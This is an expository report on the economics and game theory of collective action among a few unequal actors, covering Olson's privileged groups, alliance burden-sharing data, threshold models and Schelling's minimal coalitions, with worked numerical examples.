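# Critical Mass and Collective Action Among a Few Unequal Actors

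## Collective goods, free riding and thresholds

Collective action is what the members of a group do to obtain something that benefits all of them. Social scientists have long asked why some groups manage it while others, with just as much to gain, do not. The answer depends largely on how much any one member can affect the result. If a hundred thousand people march against a law, any one of them could stay home without affecting whether it is overturned. Centola (2013) observes that the success of strikes, protests and revolutions typically depends on how many people take part, not on how much any one of them gives.

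In an industry of five firms, by contrast, one firm may decide the outcome, and everyone in the industry knows which one. Suppose all five would earn more if they produced less and the price rose. If the largest firm keeps its factories running at full capacity, the price may not rise at all. The great powers are in a similar position when they negotiate limits on arms, and so are the few companies that develop the most capable AI systems.

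### Collective goods and free riding

A collective good is a benefit that reaches every member of a group if it reaches any, whether or not they helped to provide it. Clean air is the usual example, but the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action* set the terms of the modern debate, preferred examples from business. In his dictionary article *collective action* (Olson 2008), he describes farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. The tariff raises the price for every farmer, including those who never paid dues to the organization that lobbied for it.

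Economists often add the condition that one person's use of a public good must leave no less for anyone else. Fish in the open sea don't meet this condition, because anyone may catch them but each catch leaves fewer for others. The discussion below doesn't depend on this condition. The word "good" also doesn't imply approval. A cartel's high price is a collective good for its member firms, although it is a loss to their customers.

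Members can contribute to a collective good by giving something up, such as money or time, or by not doing something they would otherwise do. Limits on pollution, output and weapons all require members to hold back, and a member that refuses can benefit from the others' restraint while also gaining from carrying on as before.

Free riding is enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sets out conditions that make this strongly tempting: what a member receives depends mainly on what the others do, the member would probably lose more by contributing than that contribution would return, and the member's decision has little effect on theirs. Olson's farmer can then reason that if the others pay, the tariff will come anyway, and if they do not, his dues will not bring it about, so he keeps his money either way.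 If every farmer reasons like this, the incentive to free ride prevents the tariff, although strictly speaking no one has free ridden, because there is no good to enjoy.

From this Olson drew his book's most famous conclusion, that rational and self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interests. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that other scholars came to call this the "zero contribution thesis". But the sentence in which Olson stated it makes an exception for coercion and similar devices, and another for when "the number of individuals in a group is quite small". The exception for small groups matters more than the rule when the group is five firms or nine nuclear powers, yet even a careful review of the field by the sociologist Pamela Oliver, *Formal Models of Collective Action* (Oliver, 1993), quotes the sentence without it.

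### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory describes these incentives precisely. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff for that player, given what the others do. A choice is dominant if it is the best reply whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player is making a best reply, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

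Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to restrict output (cooperate) or produce as much as they like (defect). The payoffs below, with A's listed first, are the ones the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses for the prisoner's dilemma in his lecture *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001).

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

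If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defection is therefore A's dominant strategy, and B's too, because the payoffs are symmetrical. Both defect and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, to explain the game to psychologists.

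In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a deer only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a typical set of payoffs:

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

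Neither choice is dominant in this game. Stag is the best reply to stag and hare is the best reply to hare, so there are two equilibria, and both players prefer the one where they hunt stag. They may still fail to reach it, because a hunter who goes after the stag risks coming home with nothing, while the hare is certain. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will hunt stag, then hunting stag is worth 4*p* to A on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds, A will hunt hare. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the other hunter, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is the gain from defecting.

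Which of these games people are in can depend on small physical facts. Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes two men in a rowing boat with dinner waiting across the lake. If each has a pair of oars, each will row whatever the other does, because he wants his dinner, and cooperation is easy. If they sit side by side with one oar apiece, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, and they are in a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars but there is no dinner, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that two parties would both benefit from a joint effort is therefore not enough to tell how hard it will be to arrange.

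Repetition can also change the game. Suppose the two firms play the prisoner's dilemma above repeatedly, with a 60 percent chance of another round after each one. If both always cooperate, each can expect a total of 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5. Now suppose one firm follows the rule of cooperating until the other defects and defecting from then on. A firm that always defects against this partner earns 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one, for an expected total of 7, so cooperating is now the better reply. Against a partner who always defects, however, following the rule earns an expected 4, while always defecting earns 5. As Skyrms points out, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and the firms still need grounds for trusting each other. They also need to see what the other did last time, which is often possible among five firms but not among a hundred thousand marchers.

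David Hume argued in 1739 that cooperation is harder in larger groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each knows the other's mind and knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. With the stag hunt payoffs, the difficulty can grow quickly with group size even when nobody wants to free ride. If everyone must join for the hunt to succeed, and each of the others joins independently with the same probability, a hunter in a party of five needs to believe that probability is above 93 percent before joining, and a hunter in a party of a thousand needs to believe it is above 99.97 percent.

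Many real goods appear once enough members have contributed, rather than requiring everyone to contribute or growing a little with each contribution. The encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma gives the example of a vote in which all 25 members get the result they want if at least 13 turn out. A member who knows that exactly 12 others will vote should vote too, since that vote decides the outcome. With any other number, staying at home is better. Staying at home is therefore not a dominant strategy, and there are two sorts of equilibrium, one in which nobody votes and one in which exactly 13 members do. To reach the better one, members need a good estimate of what the others will do, and the entry concludes that only small, close-knit groups can realistically make such an estimate. When members know little about each other, their votes seem either futile or superfluous, so they again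 have an incentive to stay at home.

### Thresholds and tipping

People differ in how many others must act before they will. At a dull lecture, one listener will walk out alone, another will leave once three have gone, and a third will wait until the room is half empty. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, adapting an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on residential segregation, called this number a threshold. It can also be measured as the share of total capacity that must take part before a given actor will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978), the threshold is the point at which the benefits of acting, as the person sees them, begin to exceed the costs. Teachers without tenure have more to lose from joining a small strike than tenured colleagues do, so they can be expected to have higher thresholds. Because each person who acts adds to the number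 taking part, one act can set off the next, and a group may tip from almost no participation to almost full participation. A hunter in the two-player stag hunt has a threshold of one, because he will go after the stag if the other hunter does. A firm in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no threshold that others could meet, because it prefers to defect however many cooperate. Granovetter's model, which predicts turnout in a crowd from the distribution of thresholds, is the template for what this report calls mass tipping models.

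### What "few" and "unequal" mean

No specific number separates few actors from many. Olson starts with an industry of two large firms that would benefit equally from a tax loophole. Each firm gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be reason enough to do some. Each also noticeably affects the other's profits, so they have reason to bargain. With ten identical firms, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own lobbying, and with a million, a millionth. With a million firms, bargaining has also stopped, because one firm's refusal to contribute makes no perceptible difference to any other.

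In Olson's argument, each member's share shrinks because a fixed benefit is divided among more members. This fits a tax loophole worth a set sum, but not clean air, which is worth no less to one resident because a neighbour breathes it too. Oliver argues that when a good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger group need not find it harder to provide and may find it easier. She and Olson agree that the underlying question is whether one actor can make a noticeable difference to the result. Actors are therefore "few" when each can see the others and knows that its choice affects theirs. Five firms usually meet that description, and fifty might if three were very large and the rest watched what those three did.

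Actors are unequal when their sizes differ enough to matter. Size can mean an actor's interest, which is what the collective good is worth to it, or its resources, which are what it can contribute. The two often go together. A firm with half of an industry's sales would get about half of the gain from a higher price, and it also controls half of the output that would have to fall. But a small island state may care more about the climate than any other country does and have almost no emissions to cut. A member with a large enough interest may gain even if it provides the whole good alone, and Olson called a group with such a member privileged.

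Economists call a market of this kind an oligopoly. A Macmillan textbook defines it as a market that a few firms dominate, in which each firm recognizes that it must consider its competitors' reactions and newcomers face significant barriers to entry. The textbook doesn't specify how many firms count as "a few". The firms may be similar in size, or there may be one dominant firm and several small ones. Collective action among a few has its longest record in oligopolies, and much of it has harmed the public. In 1776, Adam Smith remarked that trades employing only a small number of people found it easiest to combine against their customers.

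Suppose five firms produce 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of an industry's output, and a common standard will hold only if firms with more than half of that output adopt it. The four smaller firms are 80 percent of the industry by number but produce exactly half the output, which is not enough, while the largest and smallest firms are 40 percent by number and produce 55 percent, which is. Saying that a third of a crowd of marchers must turn out is informative because one marcher is much like another. When the actors can be named, is it still useful to ask what share of them must join, or does one have to ask which ones?

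## Olson's privileged groups and the member who pays for all

A single member can sometimes provide a collective good for the whole group, if that member's own benefit exceeds the full cost. Olson (1965) reached this result in *The Logic of Collective Action* while explaining why large groups fail, and he discussed small groups mainly for contrast. He assumes that members weigh their own costs against their own benefits, which need not be monetary. Because the good is collective, a contributor bears the full cost of its contribution but receives only a fraction of the benefit. He also assumes that members respond to each other only when they notice a difference, which rules out any response in a very large group.

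Olson tested his conclusion about large groups on the national state. A state can appeal to patriotism and often to a shared religion or language, and it supplies the law and order that everyone needs, but no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions. States levy taxes instead, and Olson argued that other large organizations need something equivalent. He called this a selective incentive, a reward or punishment given to individual members depending on whether they have contributed.

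This conclusion may not hold for a group if one member's benefit is large enough, or if the members can see what the others do. Olson used these two conditions to define three kinds of group.

| Kind of group | Does any member gain by paying the whole cost? | Do members notice whether another contributes? | What to expect without selective incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Yes, at least one | Not required | The group will probably get some of the good, perhaps without any organization |
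| Intermediate | No | Yes | The group may or may not get the good, and needs at least tacit coordination |
| Latent | No | No | The group will not get the good |

The intermediate group resembles an oligopoly. A member who stops contributing noticeably raises the burden on the others, who may then stop too. A member who foresees this may keep contributing, but Olson thought no general theory could predict whether a member would do so. Schelling later examined whether some pair or trio in such a group would gain by acting together.

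### The condition for paying alone

A group is privileged if at least one member's interest in the good exceeds the whole cost of providing it. In terms of shares, a member will pay alone if its share of the group's total benefit is larger than the cost divided by that total.

Suppose a good costs 10 and is worth 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1 to the five members of a group. The first member can pay the full 10 and still gain 2, so it has reason to pay even if it expects nothing from the others. Now suppose the good is worth 4 to each member. The total is still 20, but a member who paid alone would lose 6, so nobody does. Three members could gain by splitting the cost, but they would have to agree to do so first.

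The same rule determines when a firm should restrict its output without waiting for its competitors. Olson applied it to an industry where production costs nothing and each firm expects the others to keep their output unchanged. If cutting the industry's output by 1 percent raises the price by 4 percent, a firm gains from cutting back only if it makes more than a quarter of the industry's output. Where the firms make 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, only the largest would cut back. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, a 1 percent cut in the industry's output would have to raise the price tenfold before any firm had a reason to restrict its own.

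A privileged group can still fail to provide the good. In a footnote, Olson imagines a group in which every member would gain by paying alone, but each refuses because it expects another to pay. He doubted that all of them would keep making this mistake permanently. But suppose two members each have an interest of 12, the cost is 10, and they decide without consulting each other. If both pay, one payment is wasted. Paying yields 2 for certain, while waiting yields 12 if the other pays and nothing if it doesn't, so the two choices are equally good when the other pays with probability one sixth. In the only equilibrium in which both behave alike, each pays with that probability, and they go without the good 25 times out of 36. A group with one such member can therefore do better than a group with two. When the interests are 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first member knows that the others will not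 pay in its place, because their interests add up to only 8, which is less than the cost.

### Why a privileged group still gets too little

Many collective goods, such as defence and clean air, can be provided in different amounts. Suppose the five unequal members can buy several units of a good at 10 each, and each unit is worth less than the one before. The largest member receives 60 percent of each unit's benefit.

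| Unit | Worth to all five | Worth to the largest member | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Second | 16 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Third | 12 | 7.2 | 10 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4.8 | 10 |

The largest member buys the first unit and stops, because the second would cost it 10 and bring it 9.6. No other member receives more than 20 percent of the benefit, so nobody else buys it either. Yet the second and third units are worth more to the group than they cost, so the group forgoes a gain of 8.

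In general, a member who receives a fraction F of the benefit stops buying when the group's gain from another unit falls to 1/F times its cost, or about 1.67 times in this case. The group would do best to continue until the gain equals the cost. The smaller the largest member's fraction, the sooner buying stops. Unequal groups therefore tend to come closer to the best amount than equal groups of the same size, but still fall short of it.

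The remedy is to share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as the benefit. If the largest member paid 6 for each unit and the others paid 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, all five would want three units and none would want a fourth. Olson saw the same problem in farm tenancies. A tenant who supplies all the labour and fertilizer but keeps only part of the crop will use too little of both, unless the landlord's share of the cost matches the landlord's share of the crop.

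### The exploitation of the great by the small

When the largest member alone pays for the good that costs 10, it receives only 60 percent of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but warned that the word carried no moral judgement. The largest member is still better off than it would be without the good.

The largest member is unlikely to make the others pay by threatening to stop, because they know it would give up a gain of 2 by carrying out the threat. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, add that a large country has little to win from such bargaining, because a small ally can contribute only a little even if it gives in. If the group has to pay for the good again every year, the large member might go without it once to put pressure on the others. This is riskier with defence, because a country that disarmed to put pressure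 on its allies might lose its independence.

Their model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which differ in how much they value defence. Each counts the other's forces as protection for itself. In the simplest version, the alliance ends up with the forces that Big Atlantis would have bought alone, and Little Atlantis buys none. The result is usually less extreme, because a country that gets free protection saves money and may spend some of it on more defence. In an all-out war, a country might not reduce its effort at all. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as American forces grew.

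To test the model, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by their national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it they spent on defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7 percent. The correlation between the rankings was .490 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship), which is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The correlation was .635 with different data for 1960. Differences in income per head did not explain the pattern.

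The largest exception was Portugal, which ranked thirteenth in national product and second in the share of it spent on defence. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO's purposes. Without Portugal, the figures for 1964 give a correlation of about .73. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that quarrels among allies can make an alliance's forces larger, because each country then has its own reasons to arm.

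NATO members also shared the cost of pipelines and supply depots, and negotiated the percentage each would pay. By Olson and Zeckhauser's figures for 1960, the United States had 63 percent of the members' combined national income and 74 percent of their combined military budgets, but it paid only 37 percent of the cost of the shared facilities. Smaller members tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on these facilities than larger members did. Under the model, sharing the cost of each additional unit should remove the tendency to exploit the largest member. But the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of their host countries, so the smaller members also had private reasons to pay. These figures are not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

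Outside NATO, the evidence was mixed. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies were more likely to pay their assessed contributions in full or to exceed them, with a correlation of .404. Olson and Zeckhauser found that foreign aid as a share of income correlated strongly with economic size in 1960, but the correlation in 1962 was weaker and not statistically significant. They suspected that donors often gave aid for national reasons, such as ties to former colonies.

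Later comparisons of alliances found the expected pattern in the Warsaw Pact as well as in NATO, and on balance in the Rio Pact, which joined states in the Americas. In the Arab Pact, however, the share of income that members spent on defence was unrelated to the size of their economies. Defence budgets also measure a country's contribution imperfectly, because they leave out part of the value of conscripts' work and include forces that a country keeps for its own purposes. Researchers therefore now treat military spending as producing both collective and private benefits, in proportions that can change with an alliance's strategy, weapons and membership.

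### Small groups or concentrated interests?

The economist Vilfredo Pareto imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. That person will work hard for the measure, and the thousand will barely resist. But the winning side is smaller and its interest is more concentrated, so the example cannot show which of these differences matters. Olson's evidence often has the same weakness. He cites a count of subgroups in a bank, where those that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14, but the count does not show whether any member's interest exceeded the cost of acting.

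The main objection to Olson is that he conflated small groups with privileged ones. A group is privileged if the good's value to some member (V) exceeds its cost (C), however many members the group has. Suppose a good costs 10 and a group of five has interests of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. If a thousand people with an interest of 1 join, the first member still gains by paying alone, so the group of 1,005 is privileged. A group of five with equal interests of 4 is not. Olson knew that large privileged groups were possible but called them "empirically trivial". He could have defined any group that provides itself with a good as small, but he saw that this would make his theory impossible to refute. He relied instead on the empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want cost more than they are worth to any one member.

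How often that hypothesis holds depends partly on whether the cost rises as more people share the good. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell compared two purchases at a university in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). If everyone in a department shares its computer terminals, a department with ten times as many people needs ten times as many terminals. A researcher who buys one with grant money therefore improves her own access only a tenth as much as she would in the smaller department. Software licensed for the whole computer costs the buyer the same however many colleagues use it. The cost of campaigning for a law, like that of the software, often depends little on how many people benefit.

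When the cost is fixed, a larger group is more likely to include someone who will pay it. Oliver and Marwell suppose that one computer user in a hundred has both the interest and the funds to connect an installation to an international network. An installation with 10 users has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. With 100 users the chance is about 63 percent, and an installation with 1,000 users is almost certain to include one.

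A larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose a software package costs $125 and users would give $5 each on average. If they would all give the same amount, it takes 25 of them, whatever the size of the group. If a few would give far more than the rest, Oliver and Marwell calculate that 15 contributors could cover the cost in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. These contributors still have to find one another, which is easier for the rich than for most people because the rich tend to know each other. Oliver and Marwell attribute the success of the wealthy few to their wealth rather than their small number.

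Even when the cost of a good is fixed, a member may stop paying for it as the group grows if crowding reduces its value. Suppose that every tenfold increase in membership reduces the value of the good to each member by about a fifth. The member whose interest was 12 in a group of five would then stop paying once the group reached 31 members, unless newcomers shared the cost. Olson drew a related distinction between inclusive groups, such as lobbies, which welcome new members because they can share the cost, and exclusive groups, such as firms in a market, which would like their competitors to disappear. He also called each firm in an exclusive group "an indispensable collaborator" in any attempt to keep the price up, which gives it a reason to hold out for a better deal.

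The economists Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), extended the objection to prizes that a group's members must divide among themselves. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning depends on its members' combined effort. If a group doubles in size, each member's share of a private prize halves. When the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, each member then puts in about half as much, and the group's total stays roughly the same. When the cost rises more steeply than that, individual effort falls by less than half, so the larger group exerts more effort in total. If part of the prize is public, so that all members enjoy it without dividing it, larger groups can exert more total effort even when costs rise less steeply.

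Esteban and Ray expect the burden of contributing to rise steeply when people give time, since a day has only 24 hours, and less steeply when rich groups give money. They suggest this is why lobbies for tariffs and lower taxes tend to be narrow, while campaigns for welfare benefits tend to be broad. But their model assumes that the members of each group are identical, and they deliberately exclude members who would provide the good alone. They therefore correct Olson's claim about group size but do not test his claim about privileged groups.

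Evidence from larger groups also counts against the simple rule that size prevents action. Oliver and Marwell cite studies of American riots and campus protests in the 1960s that found disturbances were more likely where the Black population or the student body was larger. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a collective good as well as small groups did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference.

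Olson's conclusion about politics is easier to defend as a claim about how concentrated interests are. Pecorino (2025), in *Group size paradox*, summarizes it as the claim that concentrated interests are likely to defeat diffuse ones because they are better able to provide themselves with political action. A producer for whom a tariff is worth millions may gain even after paying for a whole lobbying campaign, while a consumer who would save a few coins without the tariff will not pay to oppose it. Comparing the largest interest with the cost of a good is more useful than counting the members for predicting whether one actor will pay for the rest.

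### What happens when one player gains by giving

In *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2009), Reuben and Riedl (2007) ran a laboratory experiment that held group size constant and changed only one member's interest. The 81 participants were divided into groups of three. In each of ten rounds, every member received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common account. In the normal groups, each token in the account paid every member half a token, so a contributor lost half a token for each one given. In the privileged groups, one member received 1.5 tokens for every token in the account, and therefore gained by contributing everything, while the other two still received half a token.

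In some sessions, members could also punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. For each token a member spent on punishment, the target lost three. Earlier experiments had found that people in ordinary groups will pay to punish free riders, and that this raises contributions.

Without punishment, the privileged groups contributed more than the normal ones, as Olson would predict, though still well below the maximum. With punishment, that advantage disappeared. High-return members targeted free riders less consistently when they punished, and low-return members raised their contributions less in response. Punishment also increased inequality within the privileged groups.

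The payoffs help to explain why. If only the high-return member contributes, all three finish the round with 30 tokens. If all three contribute everything, the high-return member finishes with 90 and the other two still have 30 each. The high-return member gets the entire gain from the others' contributions, so the others have little reason to accept punishment as fair. In a normal group, full cooperation raises everyone from 20 tokens to 30. The experiment shows that a privileged member may have trouble getting others to contribute, but the result might differ if contributing left the smaller members better off.

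The others may also judge a contribution by how much the contributor gives up. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice*, compared teams in which the strongest player made a sacrifice by contributing with teams in which contributing was that player's best choice anyway. The other players were more inclined to cooperate when the strong player made a sacrifice. A member who gains more from the good than the whole cost of providing it makes no such sacrifice.

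Sacrifice does not guarantee that others will follow either. In more recent experiments with groups of four, two members received higher returns than the other two, but everyone lost money by contributing. Letting one member go first and set an example had little effect on total contributions. Volunteer leaders gave more than leaders the experimenters appointed, especially if the volunteers had the lower return. Followers also took greater advantage of the volunteers.

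## Schelling's k and the smallest coalition that gains by acting alone

Two or three members of a group may gain by providing a collective good together even when none of them would gain by providing it alone. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, worked out how many members this takes. The helmets in his title come from a magazine report on ice hockey players who still played without helmets after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a brain injury. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't wear one because the other players didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

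Schelling studied choices with only two options, such as joining an agreement or staying out. States drafting a nuclear treaty have many options, but once they have settled the text, each can only ratify it or refuse.

### The many-person prisoner's dilemma

In a game with two players, "the other player" and "everyone else" mean the same thing. With more players, some may cooperate while others defect, so the definition of a prisoner's dilemma has to cover these mixtures. Schelling proposed four conditions:

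1. All the actors have the same two options and the same payoffs.
2. Defection is the dominant choice for every actor.
3. Whatever an actor chooses, it is better off the more of the others cooperate.
4. There is a number k, greater than 1, such that k or more actors who cooperate are better off than if nobody cooperated, even if all the rest defect. Fewer than k are not.

Suppose ten identical factories pollute the lake they draw their water from. A filter costs 5 and improves the water for all ten factories by an amount worth 2 to each. A factory that installs a filter pays 5 to gain 2, whatever the others do, so not installing one is its dominant choice.

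| Factories with a filter | Payoff to each factory with a filter | Payoff to each factory without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 8 | 11 | 16 |
| 10 | 15 | – |

Schelling drew payoffs like these as two curves, one for each choice, with the number of cooperators along the horizontal axis. Both curves rise, because each additional filter helps everyone, and the curve for defectors is always higher. Every factory gets zero if nobody installs a filter. The curve for cooperators starts below zero, and k is the smallest number of cooperators for which it is above zero. Two factories with filters would each lose 1 and three would each gain 1, so k is 3.

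The three factories gain only in comparison with a lake that has no filters. They get 1 each, while the seven free riders get 6 each. As Schelling put it, the members of such a coalition may resent the free riders and still profit from cooperating. Each of the three would do better by dropping out while the other two carried on, so they may need an enforceable contract.

If one factory could gain by installing a filter when nobody else did, defection would no longer be dominant. So k must be greater than 1 in a many-person prisoner's dilemma, and Olson's privileged groups are not in one. Reaching k doesn't give anyone else an incentive to join. In the lake example, a factory outside the coalition loses 3 by installing a filter, however many others have done so.

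Organizations that decide for their members can change the game. If the ten factories belong to two such trade associations of five, ordering filters gives each member of an association 5 if the other association doesn't order them, and 15 if it does. Not ordering gives each member 0 or 10, respectively. Ordering filters is now the dominant choice for both associations, because each has more than k members. If a filter cost 11, however, k would be 6, and the two associations would be in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Schelling found that with curves of other shapes, each association might want to match the other's choice or do the opposite.

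### Counting members or outsiders

When the number of actors in a group changes, k may change or stay the same. Schelling gave the example of shipowners who want a lighthouse. Suppose it costs 100 and is worth 12 to each owner. Nine owners who split the cost pay about 11.1 each, so k is 9 whether the harbour has ten ships or a thousand. The other owners benefit without paying, but they don't make the light any less useful to those who pay.

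An agreement to catch fewer whales is different, because every ship outside it continues to deplete the stock. Suppose restraint is worthwhile only if no more than six ships hunt freely. Then k is 4 in a fleet of 10 and 24 in a fleet of 30. The useful figure is n − k, where n is the size of the fleet, because if more than that many ships hunt freely, those that hold back cannot gain, however many they are.

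For some goods, the proportion k/n is what matters. If ships carry emergency equipment to help each other, a captain in trouble cares about the chance that the next ship to pass will have it. If carrying the equipment is worthwhile only when at least half the ships do so, k is 5 in a fleet of 10 and 15 in a fleet of 30.

When a group grows, k can also rise by more than the number of newcomers. In another of Schelling's examples, more than 40 vessels at a time clog a harbour, and the members of a coalition agree to sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, a coalition of 90 has 30 vessels out at once, and the 10 outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them must join, so adding 20 owners raises k by 30, from 90 to 120. But k can fall as a group grows. If more ships make collisions more likely, the lighthouse is worth more to each owner, and fewer owners are needed to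 pay for it.

The difference matters to a few large actors when others can enter. Three firms that pay for a safety study can ignore a fourth that reads it for free, but if they restrict output to raise the price, they have to worry about a fourth that sells whatever they hold back. The temptation to stay outside can also change as a coalition grows. It rises for a whaler, who can catch more as the other ships catch less, and falls for a shipowner, whose share of the lighthouse bill shrinks as more owners join.

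The number of cooperators that is best for the group can differ from k, the size of the smallest coalition that gains. Smallpox vaccination can cause complications, and Schelling assumed that this harm rises in proportion to the number of people vaccinated, while the protection vaccination gives the population levels off before everyone has had it. If vaccinating 90 percent is best, the remaining 10 percent get the protection without the risk, and someone has to decide who they will be. The best number can even be smaller than k, in which case the cooperators lose by taking part unless the others compensate them.

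### Why a first coalition can be too large

Once some actors have committed to cooperating, the others may be able to form a second coalition. In the lake example, as long as at least three factories are left, three more can always gain by installing filters together, because each pays 5 for its own filter and gets a benefit of 6 from the three.

If seven factories form the first coalition, the three outsiders get 14 each. They would get 15 each if they installed filters together, so they have a reason to make their own agreement. If eight factories form the first coalition, the two outsiders get 16 each and would get only 15 if they both joined, so they have no reason to. Schelling concluded that a first coalition must have at least k members, but that if it exceeds k by too much, the rest have nothing to gain from a second.

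The larger coalition can leave its own members worse off. When eight factories have filters, each of the eight gets 11. If seven start and the other three follow, all ten get 15. Recruiting an eighth member could therefore leave each of the original seven with 4 less, if the last three would otherwise have reached an agreement. The eight might threaten to remove their filters unless the last two joined, but the threat isn't credible once everyone knows the eight are committed.

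### Coalitions of unequal actors

These results depend on the actors being identical, so that any three factories will do. Schelling warned that when payoffs differ, it becomes hard to work out the incentives of any part of the group, because "their preferences will depend on just which people they are". He dealt with some of these cases by ranking people by how much they give up by cooperating. In one of his diagrams, about 30 percent of the population can form a coalition that gains, but only if they are the 30 percent who give up the least. The 10 percent who give up the most would not gain by joining even if everyone else had joined.

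With five actors, we can check every coalition. Suppose a good costs 10 and is worth 8 to A, 5 to B, 4 to C, 2 to D and 1 to E. The members of a coalition share the cost, but all five actors enjoy the good. A coalition can gain if the good is worth more than 10 to its members combined, because they can then split the cost so that each pays less than the good is worth to it. An equal split won't always achieve this. If A and C paid 5 each, C would lose 1. If they paid in proportion to what the good is worth to each, A would pay about 6.7 and C about 3.3, and both would gain.

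No actor can gain alone, but A and B can gain together, since their interests add up to 13. A and C can too, with 12. If neither B nor C will join, A needs both D and E, because A and D together only break even. B, C and D can gain without A, since their interests add up to 11. These four sets, AB, AC, ADE and BCD, are the minimal coalitions. Each would stop gaining if it lost any member, and every other coalition that gains contains at least one of the four.

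The smallest minimal coalitions have two members, so k is 2. But not every pair qualifies, since the interests of B and C add up to only 9. The table compares this group with one in which each of the five actors values the good at 4, also for a total of 20.

| Size of coalition | Coalitions that gain when all interests are 4 | Coalitions that gain when interests are 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
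| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

In the equal group, k separates the coalitions that gain from those that don't. No single number does this in the unequal group, because the result also depends on which of the five actors take part. One coalition of two may gain while another of three does not.

Each of the five would also prefer a minimal coalition that leaves it out, because an outsider receives the full value of the good and pays nothing. The members together gain only what remains of their combined interest after paying 10, which is 3 for AB, 2 for AC, and 1 for ADE or BCD.

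| Actor | Gain as a member of a minimal coalition | Gain if left out | Minimal coalitions that leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less than 3 | 8 | BCD |
| B | Less than 3 | 5 | AC, ADE |
| C | Less than 2 | 4 | AB, ADE |
| D | Less than 1 | 2 | AB, AC |
| E | Less than 1 | 1 | AB, AC, BCD |

A would like B, C and D to pay. B would rather A found another partner, and C hopes A will choose B. All five would be better off with any of the four coalitions than with none. The good is worth twice its cost, but they may go without it while each waits for the others. Actors in the equal group also disagree about who should pay, but they are interchangeable, so they could draw lots. A lottery is harder to arrange in the unequal group because the possible coalitions differ in size and in how much each member must pay.

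Schelling suggested a partial solution for unequal actors, which is to count an actor as a coalition of two if it affects the others twice as strongly as an ordinary actor does and is affected twice as strongly by them. This works in the example as long as members pay in proportion to their interests. A then counts as eight identical actors with an interest of 1 each, B counts as five, and a coalition gains if it contains at least 11 of these units. It still matters which actors join, because A's eight units join together or not at all.

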